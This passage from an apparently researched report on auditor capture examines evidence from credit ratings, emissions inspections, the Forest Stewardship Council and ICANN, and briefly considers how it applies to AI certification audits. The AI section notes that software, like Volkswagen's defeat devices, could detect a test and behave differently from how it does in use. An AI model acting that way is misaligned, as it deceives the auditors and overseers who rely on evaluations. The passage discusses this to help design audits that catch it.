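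However, Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same period and reached the opposite conclusion. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from an agency they paid went on to earn higher profits, and after the switch those agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting default. Bonsall attributes this to the contract between company and agency, which encourages the company to share private information.

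Both findings could be right. Weaker companies had more reason to want a generous rating, but their private information may also have been the most useful to an agency. The switch very probably raised ratings, though its effect on their accuracy is still disputed. In Gujarat, back-checks could settle such a dispute within a fortnight, but a bond's true quality may take years to emerge, and most bonds never default.

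Later comparisons also don't clearly favor one payment model. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The agencies differ in many ways besides who pays them, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one changed its payment model.

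Investors can also want inflated ratings. Some must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yield bond gets a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit such customers. Ownership may create another conflict. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) finds that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important stakes more favorably than S&P did. Having someone else pay the auditor is therefore safe only if both the new payer and the auditor's owners want an accurate assessment.

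Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2014), in *Audit fees and auditor independence*, interviewed 36 professionals involved in certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Most thought it legitimate for the client to pay the auditor. They cited codes of ethics, contractual duties, the practice of keeping auditors out of fee negotiations, and the client's obligation to pay whether or not it gets the certificate. But the interviews also showed that auditors often adapted their behavior to a client's size and economic situation.

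Some of that adaptation may be sensible, since a small workshop needs less paperwork than a refinery. People who earn their living from a system are also poor judges of whether it is neutral. But statistical research on financial audits is divided as well. Dogui and colleagues cite a 2002 study which found that auditors who depended more on a client's fees were no less likely to qualify their opinion of its accounts. They also cite work that treats the client's power to pay and dismiss the auditor as a basic threat to independence. The ISO standard for certification bodies describes client payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

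### Competition for customers

New York State leaves car emissions tests to private garages and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers choose the garage, so garages can compete for them by being lenient but not by charging less. A satisfied driver may come back for years of profitable repairs. Failing the test made a driver 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

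*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and area. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six competitors.

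Garages were not randomly assigned to neighborhoods and the cars were not retested, so the case for misconduct depends on which garages and cars show the effect. The effect was absent at 442 garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and power companies, and so had no customers to lose. It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

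The most telling comparison is between cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and newer cars, because the test was easier to manipulate on the older ones. Both groups have a computer that records faults, and a mechanic can erase the record just before a test. Erasing it also resets several indicators, which show "not ready" until somebody has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two such indicators on the older cars but only one on the newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition corrupted the test mainly where the test was easy to manipulate, and a small change in the rules removed most of the problem.

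New garages responded to competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. But new garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than established garages, so inexperience alone does not explain their leniency. State supervision did not eliminate the effect. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of inspection stations and revoked 66 licenses, and the effect still appears in data that include that year.

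New York thus comes close to a natural test of a fixed fee without assigned auditors, and garages there were still lenient. The match is inexact because the customer still paid the garage and might bring it much more valuable repair work. An audit firm that hopes to sell a client other services is in a similar position.

### Familiarity, training and rotation

Brands often send auditors to check labor and safety conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what makes those auditors strict or lenient. In an article of the same name, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarize the results from nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less training or experience, when all its members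 were men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

The study counts the violations that auditors recorded, which may differ from the number that existed. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. For example, buyers may prefer to pay for audits of factories they already distrust, in which case buyer-paid audits would find more problems even if all auditors were equally strict. The findings on training and experience are easier to accept, because an auditor who doesn't know what a blocked fire exit or a forged timesheet looks like will miss it even without pressure from the client. A low count of violations is therefore weak evidence of capture.

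Long relationships may also make credit ratings more lenient. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, finds that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. Investors apparently noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds. The default rates make this better evidence of leniency than a count of violations, though companies that stay with an agency for many years may differ from those that leave in ways the data don't capture.

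These results suggest that auditors should rotate, but none of these studies tested mandatory rotation. Gujarat's old system suggests that rotation alone is not enough. It limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, yet 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. A plant that must change auditors can choose another lenient one, and auditors have a reason to be known for leniency if they hope to attract plants leaving their competitors.

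Rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor must learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that where this learning is expensive, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for several years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of mandatory rotation for financial auditors before Congress passed its 2002 accounting reform, but the law did not adopt it. A long assignment is less risky when the client cannot end or extend it, because the auditor then doesn't need to please the client to keep the work. The auditor may still become friends with the client's staff, however, and some researchers believe that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest.

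### Causal evidence, correlations and software

Only the Gujarat package has the support of a randomized trial. The evidence for its separate parts, and for everything else, is weaker.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment at an adequate fee, and back-checks together | Duflo and colleagues | Causal, from one randomized trial |
| Bonuses for accuracy | The jump in reported pollution in the trial's second year | Suggestive; the researchers did not randomize the timing |
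| Payment by someone other than the auditee | Jiang and colleagues; Bonsall; Hugill and colleagues | A before-and-after comparison whose meaning is in dispute, and a correlation |
| Less competition for customers | Bennett and colleagues | A correlation that held up under several demanding checks |
| Shorter relationships | Mählmann; Hugill and colleagues | Correlations; neither tested compulsory rotation |
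| More training and experience, mixed teams | Hugill and colleagues | Correlations |

How much of this applies to AI depends on what the auditor is examining. Reviewing a company's policies and interviewing its staff most resembles the factory audits and ISO 14001 certification, where a second assessor could honestly reach a different judgment. Back-checks are harder to interpret there because a disagreement doesn't prove that anyone lied. Running a fixed set of tests on software is more like measuring smokestack emissions. It may be even easier to repeat, since a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a second assessor can run the same tests on a stored copy of the software. The vendor would have to preserve the exact version that the first assessor tested and give the second one equal access.

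Software can also pass an honestly run test and still behave badly in use. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect a test and change how the car behaved. A back-check that repeated the same laboratory test would have confirmed the first result. Gujarat's audits had a milder version of this weakness. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which is one reason the back-checkers came unannounced. Back-checks of AI systems would likewise need some tests that the vendor has not seen.

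The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit and risked closure if they didn't. About one in ten had lost a utility connection in the year before the trial. Even so, only about 70% submitted reports. A company that seeks an AI certificate voluntarily can reject an assigned auditor by giving up the certificate or choosing a competing label. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors who are willing to accept the assignments. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the trial, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers could use, partly because it paid almost twice the usual price.

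## The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) balances voting power over its rules among different interests, but companies seeking its label hire their own auditors. Its record therefore shows how much fair voting can help a label whose auditors depend on their clients.

### Chambers and the pass rule

FSC has over 1,000 members, according to *Governance*, a page on its website. They meet about every three years in a General Assembly, the organization's highest authority. People and organizations with a financial interest in forestry or the timber trade belong to the economic chamber, environmental groups belong to the environmental chamber, and the social chamber includes trade unions, Indigenous organizations and community groups.

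Each chamber holds a third of the total vote, however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from the global North and the global South hold half the vote each. Two of the board's twelve directors come from each half of each chamber.

Under the FSC's statutes, a motion (a formal proposal) needs at least two-thirds of the total vote and a majority within each chamber to pass, according to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017). Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also be present or send a proxy. Under FSC guidance for the 2022 assembly, abstentions count toward this quorum but not toward the result.

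If everyone votes, half of one chamber can block a motion, because a tie is not a majority. Each chamber holds a third of the total vote, so opponents with one-sixth of the total can defeat a motion that has 83.3% support. Without the chamber rule, they would need more than a third. Northern companies hold half of the economic chamber, so they could block any motion by voting together.

Low turnout makes blocking easier. If barely more than half of a chamber votes, the half of those votes needed to block is just over a twelfth (8.3%) of what the full membership could cast.

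A motion can also fail without a vote. In 2017 the chambers took turns choosing which motion to debate next, and any motion still waiting when the assembly closed was lost. Five motions never reached a vote, including one to establish an oversight mechanism.

### What the economic chamber has blocked

Members voted on 35 motions in 2017, and the FSC published votes by chamber for 16 of them. Four of those 16 won two-thirds of the total vote and failed only because the economic chamber opposed them. Neither the environmental nor the social chamber blocked a motion that had reached two-thirds.

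Campaigners saw the same thing happen at the next in-person assembly, in Bali in 2022. Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates illegal logging, reports the votes on three reforms in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Motion 5 called for a change of culture at FSC headquarters, starting with an independent performance review. Motion 30 would have made traceability mandatory, to stop companies from passing off uncertified wood as certified. Chain-of-custody certificates allow companies to process and trade certified wood, and Motion 54 would have required any company that advertised one to handle some certified wood.

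The table shows the share of votes in favor. The 2017 figures come from the FSC and the 2022 figures from Earthsight, except for two social-chamber figures marked "about", which are calculated from the others.

| Motion | Year | Overall | Economic | Environmental | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19: strategy for forest restoration | 2017 | 67% | 34% | 73% | 96% |
| 25: digital maps of certified forests' borders | 2017 | 74% | 42% | 96% | 84% |
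| 27: guidelines on humane animal management | 2017 | 69% | 35% | 91% | 81% |
| 38: Indigenous Cultural Landscapes | 2017 | 78% | 47% | 97% | 90% |
| 5: change of culture at headquarters | 2022 | 52% | 29% | Majority | Majority |
| 30: mandatory traceability | 2022 | 74% | 46% | 90% | About 86% |
| 54: chain-of-custody advertising | 2022 | 69% | 26% | 93% | About 88% |

Earthsight's description of all three 2022 motions as vetoed by the economic chamber is misleading for motion 5. That motion received 52% of the vote, far below the two-thirds required, so it would have failed even without a chamber rule. Given how the other two chambers voted, it needed 73% support among economic members to pass.

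The veto did defeat the other two motions. Motion 30 would have passed if about 4% of the economic chamber's vote, or less than 1.5% of the total vote, had shifted.

The FSC's public summary of the 2022 assembly is consistent with these results but does not confirm the percentages. It names several motions that passed, none of which is among these three, and gives no votes by chamber. Earthsight's numbers are arithmetically possible and resemble the official ones from 2017. But Earthsight is not a neutral observer, because in 2021 it coordinated an open letter in which it and 33 other groups demanded reform of the FSC.

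Economic members may have had respectable reasons for voting no. Tracing every shipment costs money, which a small sawmill might struggle to afford. A trader may want a chain-of-custody certificate before winning a first order for certified wood. The FSC's statutes commit it to valuing the economic, environmental and social sides of forestry equally, so a chamber that votes in its own interest is using the system as designed.

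Campaigners benefit from the veto too. Another 2022 motion would have let the FSC expel members for denigrating it, according to Earthsight, whose allies were the likely targets. It won 73% of the industry vote, but the other two chambers rejected it. Still, as the theory of veto players predicts, the economic chamber can keep open any loophole in the existing rules.

An idea that members reject may still pass in another form. The 2017 assembly that rejected motion 38 also passed a single sentence supporting Indigenous Cultural Landscapes, a way of recognizing Indigenous peoples' territories. Members rejected digital maps of forest borders in 2017, but in 2021 they passed a motion to compile a digital map of certified forests worldwide, according to FSC's list of results.

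### A change that industry wanted

Motion 37 of 2022 changed the FSC's rule against certifying plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994, moving the cutoff to 2020. Pulp and paper companies had lobbied for the change for years. The board proposed it, and it won large majorities in all three chambers, including 90% of the environmental vote. Many environmental groups were keener on it than economic members were, so it is hard to attribute the change to industry pressure alone.

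Supporters hoped that companies would repair past damage in return for a chance at certification. The FSC expected the change to help restore millions of hectares and provide remedies for thousands of people harmed by poor forest management. The Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, opposed the change because it feared that APP and APRIL, two companies it blamed for clearing over 2 million hectares of Indonesian rainforest, could now regain the label. Earthsight reports that even some supporters admitted that companies might use the process to improve their image before making real progress.

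Industry wanted this result and worked for it, but that is not enough to show capture. Half of the environmental chamber could have stopped the motion, but nine-tenths voted for it. Whether the motion harmed the public depends on whether the companies restore forests and compensate communities.

### The 2025 assembly

Members took up traceability again at their October 2025 assembly in Panama. A week earlier, Earthsight had published a report alleging fraud worth $10 billion to $30 billion in certified products, according to Wood Central's *Will FSC Act on the Multi-Billion Dollar ‘Fraud’ in its Scheme?* (2025). This time members passed a motion, also numbered 30, for a "roadmap" toward a digital information and volume-control system. Volume control means comparing how much certified wood companies buy and sell, so that nobody can sell more than exists.

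The roadmap is an advance on 2022, but it commits the FSC only to planning a system and does not yet require companies to use one. FSC's summary of the assembly lists 16 successful motions. It omits two motions that appear in FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, one on strengthening the integrity of certification and one on auditors' expertise and accountability. These may have been voted down or never put to a vote.

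Passing a motion doesn't guarantee quick action either. Members passed 15 motions in 2017, but only five had taken full effect by October 2021, according to *FSC General Assembly 2021/2022* (2021) by ATIBT, a tropical timber association. Reinhardt's *FSC Governance Review 2.0* (2019) surveyed the FSC's members, staff and certified companies. Respondents overall ranked the implementation of motions as the most important governance issue, but certified companies ranked it tenth.

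### Who pays for what

The chambers vote on what auditors must check, but the company contracts with its certification body for each audit. The FSC earns its money separately, by charging certification bodies an annual administration fee.

For chain-of-custody certificates, the fee depends on how much the certification body's clients earn from forest products. The fee provides most of the FSC's income, according to its *Annual Administration Fee Update for Chain of Custody Certification*, which gives no exact percentage. The FSC defends the sliding scale as fair because companies contribute in proportion to their sales. It also expected its fee policy to fund over $10 million of investment within three to five years, partly in technology to strengthen the system's integrity.

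The fee frees the FSC from relying on donors, but it also means that the FSC's income rises as more companies join and as certified companies sell more. If a large paper company lost its certificate, its certification body would lose a client and the FSC would lose the fee on that company's sales. If the company instead moved to a more lenient certification body, only the old body would lose income, because the new one would owe the FSC the same kind of fee. The FSC can therefore be strict with individual certification bodies without losing income, as long as companies don't abandon the label.

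The FSC has a financial reason to protect its label's reputation, because a label that buyers distrust would bring in less money. But any reform that might drive companies away would also reduce the FSC's fee income, as well as the auditors' income.

### Should companies choose their auditors?

In the World Rainforest Movement's *The rot at the core of the FSC apple*, Simon Counsell of the Rainforest Foundation, a founder member of the FSC, calls the direct contract between company and auditor a "fatal flaw". He argues that certification bodies compete for years of repeat income by being lenient, in a "race to the bottom".

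Counsell's best evidence is an internal document from one certification body. According to Counsell, it showed that the body had pursued its "strategic economic interests" in Indonesia while local campaigners were calling for a halt to all certification there. At least one company got a certificate and later lost it after a long campaign. Counsell also alleges that some of the four biggest certification bodies threatened to leave the FSC if it enforced its rules too strictly. Such threats would be strong evidence of capture, but Counsell cites no document for them.

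Under Counsell's alternative, companies would contract with the FSC, which would award each audit to a certification body by competitive tender. The board would commission independent checks on a random sample of certifications every year, and the FSC would fine auditors for poor work or withhold their pay. This resembles the package that worked in Gujarat, where auditors were paid centrally, companies did not choose them, and back-checks tested their work. But Counsell's plan uses tenders, which could renew the pressure to cut costs unless the FSC set a minimum price. The FSC would also earn money from arranging audits, so it would need safeguards against its own interest in issuing more certificates.

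The Rainforest Alliance, an environmental organization that was itself a certification body, defended the existing system at the 2017 assembly. Tammy Coe, its quality assurance manager, argued that certification bodies could work independently because they rotated auditors and judged staff on quality, not on keeping clients. She wrote that companies often cared more about a good audit than a cheap one, and that auditors who knew a business could work more efficiently. She also argued that taking away companies' choice of auditor would go against the spirit of a voluntary scheme and could hurt small certification bodies, which need predictable business.

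The point about voluntary schemes is strong, because a timber company, unlike a factory in Gujarat, can avoid an assigned auditor by giving up the label. The worry about small certification bodies is easier to address, because whoever assigns the audits could reserve a share for them. That might make their income steadier than competition does. Coe's account of staff incentives describes good practice at one organization, but it is not evidence of how auditors behave when a major client threatens to leave.

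Neither Counsell nor Coe could say how often FSC auditors approve forests that should fail. Counsell proposed an independent check on a random sample, which would help to answer that question.

### What happened to motion 61

This dispute came before the 2017 assembly in Motion 61, which raised the question of whether certification bodies can deliver independent audits. Coe said the Rainforest Alliance could not support the motion's "prescriptive phrasing" but would welcome a study of the problem. Members amended the motion, and the final version called for an impartial and independent review of the auditing system to identify threats to its integrity and propose solutions.

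The motion passed with 83% of the total vote, the highest share of any 2017 motion with published figures. Support was 65% in the economic chamber, 93% in the environmental and 91% in the social. Companies did not use their veto, but by then the motion no longer required anyone to change how auditors got their work.

The FSC commissioned a report and presented it at the 2021 virtual assembly. Earthsight, which has seen the report, writes that it acknowledged the threat from direct payment and recommended more research into "how deep and how widespread certification integrity issues may be". According to Earthsight, the FSC said the main obstacles to reform were higher certification costs and the risk that few companies would take up a new system. The discussion ended without a decision.

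This account comes from a critic, and the FSC's concerns may well have been sincere. But four years after members asked for a review, the FSC had produced a call for another one. Any later motion to stop companies from choosing their own auditors would also need the economic chamber's approval. That chamber includes companies that benefit from choosing, and half of its votes could block the motion.

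### The present rules for auditors

FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) took effect in October 2025, and certification bodies have until March 2027 to adapt. Its rules concentrate on individuals' conflicts of interest. Anyone who has worked for or advised a company must wait at least three years before reviewing its audit, deciding on its certificate or handling a complaint about it. Auditors may explain what a requirement means but may not tell a company how to meet it. Staff must disclose conflicts in writing, and a committee or similar mechanism must review the certification body's impartiality at least once a year.

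The rules let companies choose their auditors but restrict switching. A company may transfer voluntarily only once in each five-year certification period. Before transferring, it must deal with the failings its current auditor found, and its certificate must not be under suspension, so it cannot escape a bad report by switching immediately to a more lenient auditor.

These limits weaken a company's threat to leave its auditor but don't remove it. If an auditor finds a serious failing in the second year, the company has to correct it but can then transfer, and the auditor loses the remaining income. If the company has already used its one transfer, the new auditor is safe until the certificate comes up for renewal, unless the company gives up the certificate and applies for a new one. The auditor still has to think about renewal. In terms of the earlier worked example, the rule makes an auditor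 less likely to lose its client for reporting honestly, but only for part of each five-year period.

The FSC uses digital audit reports, satellite and mapping data, and complaints to identify high risks to the system's integrity. Where it finds one, auditors must make at least one unannounced visit per certification period. The FSC can also require laboratory tests of wood samples, checks on the wood's origin or a change of auditor. Members had asked for better use of audit data in another 2017 motion, and Coe had suggested something similar.

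### The accreditation body

Assurance Services International (ASI) checks the certification bodies. It accredits them on its own, except in the European Economic Area and Britain, where national accreditation bodies also take part because of European accreditation rules.

Some of ASI's work is close to a back-check. In Victoria, Australia, for example, it assessed the certification body SCS by examining a company SCS had certified. According to ASI's *FSC SCS Assessment Detail*, one aim was to check whether SCS's earlier methods, findings and decision were adequate.

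After residents and environmental groups complained about forests around Gisborne, New Zealand, ASI investigated two certification bodies, SGS and Preferred by Nature. The NZ Herald reported that ASI found serious shortcomings and issued each body four major non-conformities, or significant breaches of the rules. One more would have allowed ASI to consider suspension.

ASI was evidently willing to criticize large certification bodies. But its visit followed complaints, so the case can't show how common such failures are. The case also suggests that a certification body can commit several serious breaches before it risks its accreditation, which limits how much ASI's visits deter leniency.

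The FSC's 2025 rules describe ASI as an independent third party, but Reinhardt's 2019 chart of the FSC's structure places it among the FSC's own organizations. One advantage of this closeness is that certification bodies outside Europe cannot look for a more lenient accreditation body for their FSC work, so ASI doesn't have to compete for them. But ASI may share the FSC's interest in keeping the scheme large. At the 2021–22 assembly, members passed a motion on the FSC's requirements for how ASI operates, according to FSC's *Motions Outcome*.

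A person who objects to an audit must first complain to the certification body that carried it out, which has three months to investigate. The complainant can then turn to ASI, and finally to the FSC. The FSC can also refer matters to ASI directly, and in June 2026 it said it had done so after a new report raised serious concerns about companies' reporting and auditors' diligence (FSC, 2026).

### Equal votes, unequal resources

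Chamber weights apply to votes at the General Assembly, but much of the detail in FSC rules comes from staff and from public consultations, where anyone can comment and nobody balances the responses. FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* reports who commented on a draft of the new auditor rules in late 2024. Certification bodies were the largest group, with 27 of the 98 respondents. Of the 46 respondents who were FSC members, 31 belonged to the economic chamber, ten to the environmental chamber and five to the social chamber. Economic members made up two-thirds of the members who responded, twice their share of a formal vote.

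Certification bodies have good reason to comment on rules that they must follow, and the FSC did not grant everything they asked for. It refused a request for a two-year transition period. The draft had given companies three months after a routine audit to correct a failing and 15 months to remove its cause. The final rules extend the time for correction to up to six months, but for major failings they shorten the time for removing the cause to the same six months.

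Reinhardt found a similar imbalance in how members prepare motions. The review, which the FSC commissioned, drew on input from more than 2,000 people and concluded that the three-chamber system was the FSC's main strength. But the social chamber and the South were relatively weak because they had fewer resources and were less well coordinated. Large members found it easier to promote their motions, and one social member from the South told the reviewers that northern members found it easier to write and present proposals. Many certified companies also felt powerless, because they can't vote unless they join as members.

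Moog, Spicer and Boehm (2015) were more critical in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, which traces the FSC's first two decades. They found that the FSC got different groups to write forestry standards together but failed to transform commercial forestry or stem tropical deforestation. They attributed the failure to market forces and to companies having more resources than campaign groups. Stopping deforestation is a very demanding test for a voluntary label, because landowners can refuse it. But their explanation fits the consultation figures, since a group with a third of the vote still needs staff and money to use that vote well.

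Moog and colleagues also argue that this imbalance can drive campaign groups to leave, which damages the legitimacy of the whole organization. Earthsight reports that many of the environmental groups that founded the FSC have left and now denounce it as a tool for timber extraction. Others have stayed, including the conservation group WWF, which has held a seat on the FSC's board. In Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*, WWF described the FSC as the only credible global forest certification system, but called for close scrutiny of board candidates' conflicts of interest.

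When a campaign group resigns, the environmental chamber still holds a third of the vote, which the remaining members share. But if the strictest groups leave first, the chamber may become more willing to compromise with industry. This may partly explain why 90% of the environmental vote went to motion 37, although the members who stayed may simply have thought the motion was good for forests.

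## ICANN

Companies that sell internet domain names cannot leave the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) the way a timber company can leave the FSC. ICANN's record therefore shows how industry can influence an overseer even when the threat to leave is weak.

### Who earns money from domain names

Every domain name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .org. A company or nonprofit called a registry keeps the master list of names in each one and sells them wholesale. Registrars such as GoDaddy then sell them to the public. ICANN decides which generic top-level domains may exist and which registry runs each one, and it accredits the registrars. The registries for country domains such as .uk largely set their own rules.

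These decisions are worth a lot of money. A charity that has used the same .org address for twenty years cannot easily change it, so the .org registry can count on its renewals. ICANN's contract with a registry may limit what it can charge. Other ICANN policies determine what registrars must reveal about who owns a domain name, which matters to trademark lawyers, police and people who want privacy.

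ICANN expects ordinary income of $165.1 million in the year to June 2027. Registries and registrars will supply about $162.0 million of that, or 98.1%, according to an analysis of the budget by BTW Media, a technology news site. The five regional organizations that distribute internet addresses will contribute $0.8 million.

Most of ICANN's money comes from a fee on each domain name. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) puts the standard fees at about 26 cents from the registry and 20 cents from the registrar for each year of a registration. ICANN therefore earns about 46 cents a year from a typical name, whatever the customer paid for it. Ten million extra names would bring in roughly $4.6 million a year. Registries also pay a fixed fee, which ICANN (2025) raised to $6,437.50 a quarter, or $25,750 a year.

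ICANN's finances thus rise and fall with the market it oversees. When it forecast a deficit in 2024, it cut jobs and froze pay, then raised its fees the following year. It also depends heavily on Verisign, which runs .com and provided about a third of ICANN's income in fiscal 2022, according to *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half* on the industry news site Domain Incite. The next year, Verisign's sales were sluggish and ICANN missed its income target by $2 million.

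The fee gives ICANN a reason to want more domain names, but little reason to tolerate fraudulent ones. If stricter rules removed a million fraudulent names, ICANN would lose about $460,000 a year, less than 0.3% of its income. BTW Media argues that this kind of dependence creates incentives that need to be disclosed and controlled, but that it is not proof of corruption.

ICANN also has some protection against financial pressure. Its contracts require companies to pay, and in April 2026 it held a reserve of $222 million, enough to cover more than a year of expenses. Registrars vote every year on part of their fees, and they approved the latest ones in July 2026, according to Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president. If they refused, ICANN could collect the money through the registries instead. Only 99 of 2,447 registrars voted in 2025, according to NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26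 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* (2025).

### Seats on the board and votes on policy

The companies that provide nearly all of ICANN's money choose few of its directors. ICANNWiki's *ICANN Board* lists the board's sixteen voting seats as follows.

| Who chooses | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| Nominating Committee, drawn from across ICANN's community | 8 |
| Address Supporting Organization (regional internet address registries) | 2 |
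| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (managers of country domains) | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (registries, registrars, other businesses and noncommercial groups) | 2 |
| At-Large Community (individual internet users) | 1 |
| None; the president of ICANN holds the seat automatically | 1 |

Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, generic registries and registrars together choose one of the two directors from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) and two of the Nominating Committee's 15 voting members. Directors have a duty to ICANN as a whole and do not represent the group that chose them.

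Governments advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which sends a non-voting liaison to the board. The board can reject committee advice to which no government formally objects only by a 60% vote, or ten of its sixteen directors. It must also explain its reasons and look for a solution that both sides can accept.

Companies have more power in the GNSO's council, which makes policy for generic domains. The council's 20 votes are split between two houses. In one, registries and registrars have three votes each and a Nominating Committee appointee has one. In the other, commercial groups such as trademark owners and internet providers have six votes, noncommercial groups have six, and another appointee has one.

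Most decisions need a majority in both houses, so four members of the smaller house can block a policy that the other 16 council members support. Like the FSC's chambers, this arrangement stops any one group from outvoting everyone else, but it also gives industry a veto.

Registries and registrars have a good argument for that veto, because their contracts bind them in advance to follow many of the policies the council adopts, including policies they voted against. Few companies would sign such a contract if groups that bear none of the costs could write the rules alone. But as at the FSC, the veto can also protect outdated rules.

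The council can also make it harder for the board to reject a policy. If a policy wins two-thirds of each house of the council, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds.

### The chairman's new job

In June 2011, ICANN's board voted in Singapore to let companies apply for almost any word as a top-level domain. Peter Dengate Thrush, its chair since 2007, had pushed the plan through. Less than a month later, Murphy (2011), in *Former ICANN chair joins M+M*, reported that he was becoming executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, which planned to apply for potentially dozens of the new domains. His package included options to buy 15 million of the company's shares at 8 pence each, so he stood to gain if its share price rose.

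He told Domain Name Wire, an industry news site, that the choice was "a no brainer". He thought the company was the best prepared for the new market because it could earn money from both its own domains and services to other applicants. A contributor to CircleID, another industry site, wrote that the move appeared to have gravely damaged ICANN's credibility abroad.

The timing looks terrible, but it doesn't show that the prospect of a job influenced the vote. The GNSO's council had backed expansion in 2007, and the board approved the program by 13 votes to one, with two abstentions. Dengate Thrush's own vote didn't change the result, though a chairman also influences what reaches a vote and when. Proving capture would take further evidence, such as messages showing that he and the company discussed the job before the Singapore meeting.

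ICANN tightened its conflict-of-interest rules that December. According to ICANNWiki, directors must report potential conflicts to a board committee and stay out of the matters concerned. They also may not join a new registry until 12 months after the board votes on its application.

That cooling-off period starts with a vote on a particular application, but Dengate Thrush voted for the whole program before anyone could apply, so he might have argued that the rule did not cover him. A rule that covered his case would have barred directors from joining any likely applicant for a set time after they left the board, whatever they had voted on. He left the company in October 2012.

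### The .org registry

The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit belonging to the Internet Society, runs .org. Its old contract with ICANN capped increases in the wholesale price of a domain name at 10% a year. On June 30, 2019, ICANN renewed the contract without the cap. More than 3,000 people and organizations had commented on the plan, nearly all of them against it.

ICANN argued in its defense that it is not a price regulator. Most newer domains have no price cap, and customers can keep the old price for up to ten years by renewing before an increase takes effect. ICANN also had little direct financial reason to help the registry, because it earns the same fee on a $10 name as on a $50 one. But a customer with an established .org address cannot easily switch to a cheaper domain, and renewing early delays the increase by ten years at most.

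The episode also shows a limit of balanced voting. Under ICANN's contracts, the GNSO's council cannot impose policies on wholesale prices, so its members had no vote on the matter. ICANN's staff settled it with the registry. Namecheap, a registrar, challenged the decision before an independent panel, which ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had broken its bylaws by deciding without enough openness.

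In November 2019, less than five months after the cap ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos. Opponents feared that investors would raise prices for charities that could not leave the registry. In response, Ethos offered to limit increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years.

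The Address Supporting Organization asked ICANN for documents about the .org deal, and ICANN refused to release more than it already had. ICANN's board had the power to approve or reject the transfer of a registry contract. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* points out that ICANN's community had no direct power over that decision.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, could put pressure on ICANN because it is a California nonprofit and his office supervises the state's charities. In April 2020 he opposed the sale, arguing that it could make the operation of .org less stable. After postponing its decision several times, the board refused consent on April 30 and echoed his concerns, according to The Verge Today's *Icann dot org isoc ethos capital sale rejected*. The board also objected that the registry would have to repay $360 million of debt while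 earning returns for shareholders.

Ethos complained that the refusal would let outsiders with an agenda block future transfers. The Internet Society said ICANN had acted as "a regulatory body it was never meant to be". That criticism has some merit, because ICANN had declined to regulate the registry's prices in 2019, then judged the finances of its proposed owner ten months later.

A fully captured board would probably have approved the sale, but nobody knows what this board would have done without Becerra's letter and the public campaign. As attorney general, Becerra could press ICANN from outside with legal authority that no member of its community had. Outside oversight is stronger for brokerage firms in the United States, where a federal agency routinely supervises the industry's self-regulator.

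### Whether lawyers must name their clients

Dividing votes among interest groups protects the public only if members know whose interests each participant represents. A registry could, for instance, pay someone who takes part as a member of a noncommercial group. That might be proper, but other members would want to know before counting the group's support as independent.

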